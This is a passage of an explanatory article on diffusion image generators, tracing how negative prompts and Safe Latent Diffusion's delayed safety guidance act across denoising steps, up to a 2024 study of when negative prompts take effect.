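# When Negative Prompts Take Effect During Diffusion Denoising

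## How an image generator removes noise, and where the negative prompt enters

Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and turning it into a picture through small corrections, usually a few dozen. Researchers studying negative prompts usually test Stable Diffusion, which was released openly in 2022. The user describes what the image should show in a positive prompt and what it should not show in a negative prompt, typed into a second box.

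Image generators have a separate box for the negative prompt because they handle the word "without" badly. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024) gives the example of a prompt for a nineteenth-century gentleman with a cane and without a mustache. Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw the mustache. The remedy is to move "a mustache" into the negative prompt. The model then applies the negative prompt at every denoising step, but it isn't obvious that each application helps.

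### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, laid out the version of the method that most later work builds on. It starts from the easy direction, which is ruining a picture. Fade a photograph slightly, add a little random noise, and repeat; after 1,000 rounds nothing recognisable remains. This forward process involves no learning. It also has a shortcut, because many small doses of Gaussian noise add up to one large dose, so a single line gives the result at any noise level:

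noisy image = a × clean image + b × noise

The designer fixes the weights a and b in advance for each noise level, with a² + b² = 1, so the weight on the noise rises as the weight on the picture falls.

Removing noise requires a trained neural network. During training, the program picks a picture and a noise level at random, mixes the picture with noise using the formula, and feeds the result to the network. The network outputs an estimate of the noise, called the noise prediction, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that was added. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats with the slightly cleaner result. Each pass is called a denoising step.

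An image generator removes noise gradually because its first predictions are vague. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, show that as the noise grows, even the best possible denoiser returns something close to the average of all the training images. A specific picture forms only as the noise decreases.

Still, even a vague noise prediction implies a finished picture. Turning the formula around gives it:

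predicted clean image = (noisy image − b × noise prediction) / a

The predicted clean image is the closest thing to a preview that the process offers, and it needs no extra computation. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, built their sampler (the procedure that carries out the steps) around it. Each step computes the predicted clean image, then mixes the predicted noise back in at the next lower level. They also noticed that the training objective depends only on the noise levels, not on the path between them, so a model trained on 1,000 levels can skip most of them when it generates. This made sampling 10 to 50 times faster. In its basic form, their sampler adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise and prompts always give the same picture. Researchers can therefore test timing by changing only when a negative prompt is on and comparing the pictures.

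Stable Diffusion does all of this on a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent image, instead of on pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained an encoder that compresses a picture into this grid and a decoder that turns the grid back into pixels. In one of the settings they tried, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, so a 512-by-512 picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid. Denoising the grid takes much less computation than denoising pixels, and the decoder runs only once, at the end. The "noisy image" in papers on such models is a noisy latent.

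### Counting progress

Papers state the moment at which something happens in two ways. One is the step number, step k of N, where step 1 starts from pure noise. The other is noise time t, which falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. If the steps are evenly spaced, the image that enters step k has

t = 1 − (k − 1)/N

so step 3 of 10 begins at t = 0.8, and step 10 of 30 at t = 0.7. Many papers write the training level in place of the fraction, 800 for 0.8, and there a high number means an early step.

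A step number converts only roughly to a noise level. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares three common rules for picking 10 levels out of 1,000. Step 3 is level 800 under one rule, 778 under another and 701 under the last, which skips the noisiest level and starts at 901.

A given share of the steps does not remove the same share of the noise. The amount of noise left at a given t depends on the schedule, which differs between model families. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (Xiao, Yariv and colleagues, 2026) describes the flow-matching approach that recent models increasingly use, in which the mixture follows a straight line, with weight 1 − t on the clean image and weight t on the noise. The table compares these weights with those from Stable Diffusion's schedule.

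| Noise time t | Stable Diffusion: image weight | Stable Diffusion: noise weight | Flow matching: image weight | Flow matching: noise weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In Stable Diffusion, then, the first fifth of the levels removes very little noise. A sampler can instead remove most of the noise early. Karras and colleagues recommend large steps at high noise and small ones near the end. With their settings, the noise starts at a standard deviation of 80 and falls by roughly 97 percent, to about 2.5, halfway through the steps. A phrase like "the first 20 percent of steps" therefore means little unless the reader knows which sampler was used.

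The predicted clean image is less reliable early in denoising because its formula divides by a, the image weight, which is smaller then. Under Stable Diffusion's schedule, an error in the noise prediction grows about fivefold in the predicted clean image at t = 0.8 and shrinks to a little over half its size at t = 0.2.

Flow-matching networks predict a velocity, the noise minus the clean image, whereas older networks predict the noise. This difference matters less than it may seem, because *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (Davidson, Issachar and Benaim, 2026) shows how to convert between noise, velocity and clean-image predictions. On the straight-line schedule, the predicted clean image is the noisy image minus t times the velocity.

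### How the prompt reaches the picture

The prompt enters at every step, through a mechanism called cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues built into the denoising network. A text encoder turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. From each token's vector the network computes a key and a value, and from each location in the noisy image it computes a query. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value flows into the location. In symbols, the weights are

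M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where Q holds the queries, K the keys, d is their length, and softmax turns the scores at each location into positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying M by the values gives the update to the image features. The weights for a single word, laid out over the image, are its cross-attention map.

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that these maps affect an image's composition. They generated an image of a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake and forced the network to reuse the maps from the first run. The new images kept the original composition. When they reused only the starting noise, the composition was completely different.

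Researchers also use the maps to interpret a model. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarged the maps from inside Stable Diffusion and combined them into one heat map per word, then checked the heat maps for nouns against the outlines of the objects. Applied one step at a time, this technique can show how a word becomes linked to a region of the picture. Xiao and Legrady (2026) did this for 60 prompts in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, and they warn that a map is neither a true object outline nor a full account of what caused what.

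### Guidance, and the negative prompt in the formula

On top of cross-attention, generators use a device that makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced it for models that take a class label such as a dog breed, and it carried over to text. During training they blanked out the label at random some of the time, so one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each step of generation the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them. With text, the version without a condition uses an empty prompt:

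guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the prompt − w × prediction with an empty prompt

This is the same as taking the prediction with the prompt and adding w times the difference between the two predictions, where w is the guidance scale. With a larger w, the images follow the prompt more closely but vary less.

A negative prompt needs no new machinery. It takes the place of the empty prompt, as Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, write it:

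guided prediction = (1 + w) × positive prediction − w × negative prediction

Suppose the scale w is 6.5 and, for one number in the latent grid, the positive prediction is 0.40 and the negative one is 0.30. The guided value is 0.40 + 6.5 × 0.10 = 1.05. If both predictions were 0.40, the guided value would stay at 0.40. So the negative prompt affects the guided value only through the difference between the two predictions, which the scale multiplies.

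The same formula holds for predicted clean images, because the conversion from noise prediction to clean image is linear and the weights 1 + w and −w sum to 1. In effect, the step moves toward a point beyond the positive prompt's image, on the side away from the negative prompt's image.

Papers define the guidance weight differently, which can cause mistakes when comparing settings. Lin and colleagues write the guided prediction as the negative prediction plus a weight times the difference between the positive and negative predictions. That weight equals 1 + w, where w is the weight used by Ban and colleagues, so Lin and colleagues' setting of 7.5 corresponds to w = 6.5. Koulischer and colleagues start from the empty-prompt prediction and push away from the negative prompt relative to it, so their scale differs from both.

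The network computes the positive and negative predictions from the same noisy image, but separately. When it processes the negative prompt, "a mustache", it has no access to the positive prompt, "a gentleman with a cane", and vice versa. The two predictions are combined only in the formula's subtraction. The positive prompt can therefore influence the negative prediction only through the noisy image left by previous steps, and Ban and colleagues attribute the delay they found in negative prompts to this dependence.

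### Why layout comes before detail

What a prompt can change at a given step depends on how much of the picture has already formed. Large shapes form early and details last, as Ho and colleagues saw in 2020 when they displayed the predicted clean image at successive steps.

Any picture is a sum of patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture, and in natural images the broad patterns are far stronger. According to Xiao and colleagues, a pattern's power is inversely proportional to its frequency raised to an exponent between 2 and 3, so a pattern ten times finer has 100 to 1,000 times less power. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so adding it hides the finest patterns first and the broadest last, as *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) explains. Denoising reverses this order, which is mostly why the broad patterns appear first.

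Xiao and colleagues go further and calculate when each pattern surfaces under flow matching. If noise has power 1 and a pattern has power P, the network can do little better than treat the pattern as noise until t falls to

t = 1 / (1 + √(δ / (P(1 + P − δ))))

where δ is the error one is willing to tolerate. With δ at 0.01, a pattern as strong as the noise emerges at about t = 0.93, one with a hundredth of that power at t = 0.5, and one with a ten-thousandth at about t = 0.09. The derivation treats the patterns as independent and Gaussian, which real pictures are not, so these are guide values. But the authors also put the idea to work. On FLUX.1-dev, a recent text-to-image model, they ran the early steps at reduced resolution and made generation 1.66 times faster, while an automatic quality score slipped only from 1.095 to 1.049. That would be hard to explain if the early steps were busy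 with detail.

Davidson and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing the predicted clean image with the finished one, frequency band by frequency band. The low bands matched early, while the highest filled in only at the very end. A flaw in Stable Diffusion also shows that an image's coarsest property, its overall brightness, can be detected under almost total noise. Lin and colleagues discovered that the picture still has a weight of 0.07 at the noisiest training level, and this was enough for the network to learn to infer the overall brightness. Pure noise has an average of zero, so at generation time the model infers medium brightness and fails at a simple request for a solid black background.

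A prompt names things like glasses, not frequencies, and the evidence on when such things form is looser but points the same way. *ProSpect* (2023) reports that layout comes first, then content, then material and style. Hertz and colleagues found that the attention maps of the early steps already contain the structure of the image. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in a prompt but kept the bicycle's maps through every step, the car came out as a bicycle. Releasing the maps partway let the car take its own shape. In the 30-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that Xiao and Legrady recorded, the maps changed most in the early steps and only slightly in the late ones. They split the run into four phases for convenience and don't claim that the same phases hold for newer models such as FLUX, or for other samplers.

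### The scores that experiments report

The main measure in safety experiments is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts written to elicit unsafe images that still produce one. If 30 prompts out of 100 get through, the rate is 30 percent, and lower is safer. A person or program judges each image, so the rate depends on the judge as well as the generator. The rate also doesn't measure any loss of usefulness, so a generator that returned only grey squares would score 0 percent, the best possible result.

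For that reason, most papers add two measures of ordinary usefulness. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using CLIP, a separate model that places texts and images in a common space. A higher score is better. FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, measures image quality by comparing a large batch of generated pictures with real ones. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a list of features, and FID is the distance between the two collections of features, so lower is better. Karras and colleagues generate 50,000 images for each FID value. FID also depends a good deal on which real pictures are used. The same model from Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones. FID values from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods, and it is more useful to compare a method with the baseline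 measured alongside it.

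## 2022 and 2023: negative prompts at every step, and the first delayed safety guidance

Negative prompting began in 2022 as a small change to open-source code, when a developer who goes by AUTOMATIC1111 added it to a free interface for running Stable Diffusion. The developer's own account appears in *否定提示* ("Negative Prompt"), a Chinese machine translation of the interface's documentation. As far as AUTOMATIC1111 knew, nobody had used the method before. Users liked it because it removed common deformities such as extra limbs and left the main prompt's 75 tokens free for what they wanted in the image.

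Negative prompting became much better known in late November 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0. The new version had a different text encoder, and old tricks for improving a picture, such as adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, stopped working. Negative prompts worked very well, according to *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results*, a note of 29 November on Simon Willison's blog that recommended experiments by the blogger Max Woolf.

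Woolf fixed the starting noise and compared pictures with and without various negative prompts. With "trees, green" as the negative prompt, his "cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dali" became stranger but was still a forest of sorts. Generic negative prompts such as "ugly, boring, bad anatomy" often made pictures clearer and more detailed. But when he asked for a cartoon hedgehog with human teeth, they progressively removed the teeth. In all these comparisons, Woolf varied the words of the negative prompt but not the steps at which it applied.

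The benefit depended on the model. In Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *How to use negative prompts?*, two or three negative words visibly improved portraits from Stable Diffusion 2.1, but the improvement in version 1.5 was hard to see. The tutorial speculates that the new text encoder or the removal of sexual images from the training data caused the difference. DreamStudio, Stability AI's web service, did not accept negative prompts when version 2.0 came out. Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, reported that DreamStudio added them with version 2.1.

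### Why every step was the default

Negative prompts applied at every step by default because of how the code already worked, not because of an experiment. For classifier-free guidance, the sampler made two predictions at each step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. AUTOMATIC1111 replaced the empty prompt with the user's list of unwanted items, which Stable Diffusion Art's *How does negative prompt work?* calls hijacking the empty-prompt prediction. The sampler still made two predictions per step, so the feature required no extra computation.

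To save time, the sampler has to drop guidance altogether at some steps. Limiting the negative prompt to some steps would not have been enough, since the sampler would still have needed an empty-prompt prediction at the others. AUTOMATIC1111 later accepted a contributor's option that drops guidance, in *Merge pull request #9177 from devNegative-asm/master*. Once the noise falls below a user-set threshold, the sampler skips the negative prediction at every other step and uses the positive prediction alone. According to a comment in the code, alternating avoids the loss of quality that a high threshold would normally cause.

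The option is off by default. Its help text, which appears in AUTOMATIC1111's *raise maximum Negative Guidance minimum sigma due to request in PR discussion*, describes it as skipping the negative prompt at some steps "when the image is almost ready", but the setting allowed skipping to begin much earlier. The threshold is a ratio of noise to image, and its original maximum was 4, which Stable Diffusion's schedule reaches at about t = 0.75. A user could therefore skip the negative prompt at some steps throughout the last three quarters of the noise levels, and AUTOMATIC1111 then raised the maximum further.

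### Waiting until the picture has formed

Other users instead kept the negative prompt out of the early steps with prompt editing, an interface feature that changes the words of a prompt partway through a run. The interface's credits, in the code update *Merge branch 'AUTOMATIC1111:master' into master*, list the developer Doggettx for the original idea. The feature list suggested starting with a watermelon and switching to an anime girl midway. Word of the feature spread slowly, and in July 2023 Harmeet's *Prompt Editing in Stable Diffusion Automatic1111* still described it as a very recent discovery.

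Stable Diffusion Art applies the feature to a negative prompt. The author starts with a portrait made with version 1.5 and wants the hair to cover the ear, so "ear" goes into the negative prompt with a weight of 1.3, then 1.6, then 1.9. (A weight of 1.3 makes a word count 30 percent more.) The hair covers more of the ear at every weight, but at 1.9 the composition changes as well. To keep the high weight without that side effect, the author writes the negative prompt like this:

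[the: (ear:1.9): 0.5]

In a 20-step run, the negative prompt is now "the" for steps 1 to 10 and the heavily weighted "ear" for steps 11 to 20. "The" is only a placeholder, since it gives the same picture as no negative prompt. The new portrait stays much closer to the original, and the hair still covers the ear. According to the author, the early steps matter most, while the later ones only adjust details such as hair over an ear. In a second example, "painting cartoon" takes effect after 30 percent of the steps, also with a weight of 1.9, and makes a picture more photographic without changing it much otherwise.

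If the steps are evenly spaced, step 11 of 20 begins at t = 0.5. By then the broad layout is largely in place, so a strong push away from ears is less likely to disturb it. The example shows that a negative prompt can hide a small feature without acting in the first half of the run. But the late version also applied "ear" at half as many steps, so that may be what preserved the composition, rather than the timing. Using "ear" only in steps 1 to 10 would have separated the two explanations, but the author doesn't try it. The comparison also uses only one portrait, judged by eye.

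### Warm-up and momentum in Safe Latent Diffusion

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) built a similar delay into a safety method meant to remove unsafe content while changing as little else as possible. Negative prompts often produced a completely different image, as CVPR Daily reported when the researchers presented their work at the 2023 CVPR computer vision conference. Using the negative prompt for safety would also have taken it away from users.

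Their method therefore makes a third noise prediction at each step, for a fixed list of 20 unwanted things that runs from "hate" to "cruelty". Writing "prompt", "empty" and "unsafe" for the noise predictions with those three texts, and s for the guidance scale, the formula is

guided prediction = empty + s × (prompt − empty − safety term)

safety term = m × (unsafe − empty)

The sampler works out the multiplier m separately for each number in the latent grid. Where the prompt prediction exceeds the unsafe prediction by a set threshold or more, m is zero. Elsewhere m is the size of the gap between the two predictions times a safety scale, up to a cap of 1. (The paper's printed formula has a maximum where its text describes a cap.)

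When m is 1 everywhere, the safety term works almost the same way as an ordinary negative prompt. It pushes the guided prediction away from the unsafe one by s × (unsafe − empty), while an ordinary negative prompt pushes it by (s − 1) × (unsafe − empty). The safety method therefore differs mainly in where in the latent it pushes, and at which steps.

One of the two settings that control the steps is the warm-up, the number of steps at the start when the sampler leaves out the safety term. Schramowski and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half the run. They reason that a large safety adjustment at the beginning could change the picture drastically before its main parts exist, so it is better to let a first version form and revise it if necessary.

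That leaves time for something unsafe to form, and if it fills much of the picture, removing it takes a stronger correction. The second setting, momentum, addresses this by adding a running average of earlier safety terms to the current one:

safety term = m × (unsafe − empty) + c × momentum

next momentum = β × momentum + (1 − β) × safety term

Here c sets how much momentum to add, and β sets how slowly the average changes. Momentum starts at zero and builds up during the warm-up, even though the safety term doesn't yet affect the image. The network therefore has to make all three predictions from step 1, so the warm-up saves no computation.

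Suppose that, for one number in the latent grid, m × (unsafe − empty) equals 1 at every step. The paper's Strong preset has a 7-step warm-up, with c = 0.5 and β = 0.7. Momentum is then 0.30 after the first step, 0.56 after the second and 1.36 after the seventh. The first safety term to reach the image, at step 8, is 1 + 0.5 × 1.36 = 1.68, which is 68 percent larger than it would be without momentum. Later terms climb towards 2.

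In a real run, the predictions change from step to step and the early ones are vague, so momentum may keep pushing in a direction that no longer fits the picture. How long this lasts depends on the preset. Each step's contribution shrinks by 15 percent at every later step with Strong and by 42 percent with the milder Medium, so with Medium only the last few warm-up steps still count when guidance begins.

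### What the four presets imply

Schramowski and colleagues tested four presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They collected 4,703 prompts from an online gallery of users' pictures, choosing ones likely to produce inappropriate images, and generated ten images for each. Two automatic classifiers then judged the images. The table gives each warm-up as a starting point in a run of 50 evenly spaced steps, roughly the length the researchers describe as typical.

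| Preset | Warm-up steps | First guided step of 50 | Noise time t there | Safety scale | Threshold | Momentum c | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | – | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 16 | 0.70 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 11 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 8 | 0.86 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% | 18.28 |
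| Max | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.76 |

The warm-up gets shorter as the suppression gets stronger. The Weak preset usually removes superficial blood splatters but leaves severe injuries. When a prompt leads to nudity, Medium tends to add something like a bikini, and the two strongest presets something closer to a dress. FID worsens as the presets get stronger, but in a user study people judged the guided images equal or better in quality a little over 60 percent of the time with every preset. The researchers recommend at least a few warm-up steps, but Max, which they suggest for sensitive uses such as applications for children, has none.

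The table doesn't show whether starting guidance earlier makes it safer, because the other settings change too. From Weak to Max, the safety scale rises 25-fold, momentum is added, and the threshold goes from 0 to 1, which lets the safety term act on far more of the latent. Any of these changes could account for much of the fall from 29 to 9 percent. The 9 percent is also uncertain. The researchers estimate that the classifiers' false alarm rate is about the same, so Max may be letting almost nothing through.

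An ordinary negative prompt containing the same list left 18 percent of images inappropriate. Medium, which starts after the first ten steps, did about as well at 19 percent, and Strong, which starts after the first seven, did better at 13 percent. Guidance evidently doesn't need the earliest steps to match a negative prompt that runs throughout, at least when momentum helps it catch up. Strong and Max suppressed unsafe content better than negative prompting, as the researchers say their method does, but Weak and Medium did not.

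Schramowski and colleagues came closest to isolating the warm-up in a grid of sample pictures. They switched momentum off, fixed the guidance scales, and tried warm-ups from 5 to 25 steps at several thresholds. Longer warm-ups changed the composition less. This supports waiting as a way to preserve an image, but the grid shows variations on only one image and gives no rate of unsafe results, so it doesn't show how much each extra step of waiting reduces safety. Another set of pictures shows how images develop during denoising under the presets. Clothing appears earlier with stronger presets, and with Max no inappropriate image appears at any stage, but here too the presets differ in more than their timing.

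Developers could use the presets without settling these questions. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists all four by name for the company's widely used software library, so a developer who chose Max also chose to start safety guidance at step 1.

### What nobody had measured by the end of 2023

Both the ear trick and the warm-up are based on the idea that layout forms before detail. That idea was sound, and it explains why a late change doesn't alter the composition. But knowing what can still change in a picture at a given step isn't enough to tell whether a negative prompt can target what it names at that step.

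An early negative prompt might keep an object from forming, which would justify starting at step 1, as Max does. Or it might have nothing to act on yet, in which case using it in the first steps would add no safety and could still disturb the rest of the picture. The evidence from 2022 and 2023 fits either account. Choosing between them required keeping the prompts, starting noise and guidance strength fixed, changing only the steps at which the negative prompt was on, and recording what happened to the object. Ban and colleagues were the first to measure when a negative prompt acts, in 2024.

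## 2024: attention maps and step tests show that negative prompts act late

Ban and colleagues posted their study in June 2024, and the European Conference on Computer Vision published it that year as *When and How Do Negative Prompts Take Effect?* They used Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps in all their experiments. They recorded the model's attention at every step, and they also switched the negative prompt on at different steps and checked whether the unwanted object disappeared. In both tests they found what they call the delayed effect, in which a negative prompt locates its target some steps after the positive prompt has begun to form it.

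### Where the word "glasses" points at each step

The attention maps are a variant of the heat maps of Tang and colleagues, which averaged over all the steps and so hid any change during the run. Ban and colleagues kept a separate map for each step and looked for the first step at which a word's map covered the right place, which for "glasses" is the face.

In a picture of a woman, the attention map for "glasses" covers her head within the first four steps when the word is in the positive prompt, but doesn't reach her face until step 8 when it is in the negative prompt. Adjectives show the same lag. When "rusty" is the negative prompt for a picture of a coin, its map settles on the coin only after the coin has formed.

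The negative word acts later than the positive word but still early in the run, since step 8 of 30 begins at t = 0.77. Under Stable Diffusion's schedule, the picture then has a weight of only about 0.22 in the noisy image, and a person would see little but static.

The delay arises because the positive and negative predictions share only the noisy image. Suppose the positive prompt is "a woman" and the negative prompt is "glasses". At step 1 the image is pure noise, so when the network processes "glasses", its input doesn't indicate that there will be a face, let alone where. According to Ban and colleagues, the negative prediction at this stage tends towards an object in the middle of the picture, whatever the positive prompt describes. The positive prediction moves the image slightly towards a woman, so the next noisy image contains a faint trace of her. After several steps the trace is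 clear enough for the network to match "glasses" to her face.

A word in the positive prompt doesn't have this problem. When "woman" and "glasses" are both in that prompt, the network can place them together from the start.

If this explanation is right, the delay should shrink when the two prompts interact earlier in the computation, which Ban and colleagues suggest trying. A later method, *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025), offers some support. It applies the negative prompt inside the network's attention layers, before there are two finished predictions to subtract. Its effect is strongest in the early steps, and applying it in only the first quarter of the steps preserves most of the benefit. This removed a close-up view, for instance, but finer changes, such as to a lion's face made of smoke, improved with more steps. The delay is therefore specific to the ordinary negative prompt,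 rather than common to all negative guidance.

### A ratio for the strength of a negative prompt

To go beyond single pictures, Ban and colleagues defined a strength ratio. It divides the attention to the negative word by the attention to the most closely related word in the positive prompt. For "glasses" that word is "woman". In symbols,

r_t = Σₖ ‖Fₖ(negative word)‖ / Σₖ ‖Fₖ(positive word)‖

where Fₖ is the word's map in layer k at step t, and the double bars stand for the size of the map, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Here t is a step number, not the noise time.

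The researchers computed the ratio for 10 pairs of prompts, with 10 random starting noises for each, and plotted nouns and adjectives separately. The ratio for nouns starts near 1, peaks around step 5 (t = 0.87), and then falls. The ratio for adjectives starts below 1, climbs between steps 5 and 10, and levels off around step 10 (t = 0.70).

Ban and colleagues attribute the two shapes to whether the target stays in the image. A noun such as "glasses" names the thing to remove. Once the word matches that object and the negative prompt begins to cancel it, less and less of the image matches the word, so attention drops. An adjective such as "ugly" or "rusty" describes something that stays in the picture. It matches little until the object appears, and continues to match afterwards.

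They call the step at which a negative prompt first attends to the right place the critical step, and they use these curves to put it at about step 5 for nouns and step 10 for adjectives. But the ratio doesn't measure where the attention falls. Suppose a map has four locations and a total attention of 1. Its size is 0.5 if each location has 0.25, and 1 if one location has everything. The ratio therefore doubles when all the attention moves to one location, whether that location is on the face or in a corner. The ratio can also rise because attention to "woman" has dropped. In the picture of the woman, the map for "glasses" reached the face three steps after the average peak for nouns. Step 5 is thus a rough average over a few prompts, and the critical step for a particular image may come much later.

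### What attention can and cannot show about cause

Another, more basic problem is that attention maps show which parts of the image attend to a word, but not whether the image would have been different without it.

Kong, Liu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition* (2023). They ran the model backwards to turn captioned photographs into noise, then regenerated each photograph with one word missing from its caption. Sometimes removing the word made no difference, even though the word's attention map highlighted the matching object. Leaving "bed" out of a caption about a woman in a hospital changed nothing, presumably because the model would generate a hospital patient on a bed anyway.

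Kong and colleagues found a better predictor than attention of whether a picture would change. They compared the noise prediction for the full caption with the prediction for the caption minus the word, and added up the squared differences over all noise levels. Attention was slightly better at locating objects, overlapping the object's true outline by 34.5 percent on average, against 32.3 percent for their measure. So the maps are reasonable evidence that attention for "glasses" is on the face by step 8, but weaker evidence that the word starts to affect the picture then.

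Two other findings make the maps harder to interpret. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes a prompt with a cat and a frog for which the model drew only the cat. The map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions because the image contained no frog. A misplaced map for "glasses" in the first steps may likewise mean only that the image has no glasses yet, and the negative prompt could still be changing something else. Tang and colleagues found that attention for adjectives spreads across the image far beyond the noun they describe, so part of the high plateau for adjectives may come from this spread rather than from attention to the correct region.

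The guidance formula multiplies the same difference between noise predictions that Kong and colleagues measured. In *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this difference to explain the same delay in video generators. While the image is almost pure noise, the positive and negative prompts lead to similar predictions, so the difference is small and the negative prompt has little effect. Its effect grows later, when the layout already exists, so it can weaken unwanted content but not prevent it.

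This is compatible with the account of Ban and colleagues, in which the early push has the wrong target. The two papers disagree more about how much an early push affects the picture. Hao and colleagues expect it to have very little influence on the layout, whereas Ban and colleagues warn that it can distort the picture considerably. Even a small push could do so if later steps build on it. Attention maps can't resolve this disagreement because they don't show how turning the negative prompt on or off changes the finished picture.

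### Changing the step at which the negative prompt starts

Ban and colleagues also switched the negative prompt on at different steps, for several combinations of positive and negative prompts, and counted how many consecutive steps it needed to remove the object. The counts form U-shaped curves when plotted against the starting step, with the lowest point around step 5. The table gives their figures for one combination, including the step at which the negative prompt had finished removing the object.

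| First step with the negative prompt | Noise time t there | Steps needed | Last step needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | about 10 | about 10 |
| 6 | 0.83 | about 4 | about 9 |
| After 11 | 0.63 or less | removal fails | – |

The last column is the most informative. If the negative prompt had done part of the work in steps 1 to 5, then starting at step 1 should have allowed it to finish sooner. It finished at about step 10, no sooner than when it started at step 6. For this object, the first five steps of negative prompting contributed nothing to the removal. (The apparent extra step is too small a difference to show that they did harm, since both counts are approximate.)

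The evidence from 2022 and 2023 did not settle whether an early negative prompt stops an object from forming or has nothing to act on yet. The start-step test favours the second explanation. Unlike the attention maps, this evidence comes from changing the step at which the negative prompt starts and observing the result. The test is small, though, and covers only a handful of prompts for ordinary objects.

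Ban and colleagues suggest that removal fails after step 11 because the object's shape and structure are mostly fixed by then. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, investigated this on a larger scale by changing the positive prompt partway through a run. To test insertion, for example, they switched from "a realistic photo of a person" to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then used a model that answers questions about images to check whether the new feature had appeared. They repeated this at every step, with 100 random starting noises, for about 800 combinations of concept and context.

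Accessories were among the features that Sammani and colleagues could add latest in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Switching prompts at t = 0.58 succeeded 70 percent of the time on average, and switching at t = 0.46 succeeded half the time. In a 30-step run, those are roughly steps 14 and 17. They also tried starting with the concept in the prompt and then removing it. Deletion tended to fail considerably earlier than insertion, though the point varied by concept. One reason they give is that the prompt has been steering the image towards the concept since the first step.

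This fits the cut-off that Ban and colleagues found, although a negative prompt might still work somewhat later than dropping a word does, because it pushes the image away from the object instead of only removing the request for it. Sammani and colleagues also consider their deletion scores less stable than their insertion scores, which they use as their main measure.

The cut-off also doesn't apply to every kind of change. Stable Diffusion Art delayed a negative prompt for an ear until t = 0.5, or step 16 of 30, and it still worked. But the ear was a small detail, and the word had almost double weight. A complete object is harder to remove so late at ordinary weight.

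Sammani and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, which use flow matching, generally fix concepts earlier than older diffusion models do. For accessories in Stable Diffusion 3.5, the 70 percent point came at t = 0.62 instead of 0.58, and the gap was larger for many other features. A developer who copies step numbers from Stable Diffusion 2 may therefore start the negative prompt too late in these newer models.

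### The window from step 5 to step 15

Ban and colleagues used the start-step test to derive a simple schedule for removing an object while leaving the rest of the picture alone. The schedule applies the negative prompt only from step 5 through step 15 (11 of the 30 steps, from t = 0.87 down to t = 0.50).

The window for negative guidance opens after only four steps and closes at the halfway point, but later papers tend to describe this schedule loosely. *VSF* (2025) summarises the advice as applying negative guidance later, and *Zero-Shot Object Removal via Attention Masking, Latent Anchoring, and Refinement* (Taghizadeh, Krumnack and Kühnberger, 2026) places the best moment "around the middle" of the run.

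To test the window, the researchers took 1,000 text prompts from each of six datasets and ran each prompt with 5 random seeds, producing 30,000 original images. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can analyse images, listed the objects in them. The researchers then regenerated the images with these objects in the negative prompt, once with the negative prompt active at every step and once with it active only within the window. GPT-4V judged whether the objects were gone, and people also judged some of the results.

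The paper's table of results needs careful reading, because its caption appears to swap two columns. With GPT-4V as the judge, the average removal rates in these columns are 54.16 and 63.46 percent. According to the caption, the first belongs to full-length negative prompting and the second to the window, so the window would have removed more objects while using about a third of the steps. But the table also gives a relative rate, which the text defines as the window's removal rate divided by the full-length rate. Its average is 85.37 percent. The two possible divisions are

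54.16 / 63.46 = 85.3 percent

63.46 / 54.16 = 117.2 percent

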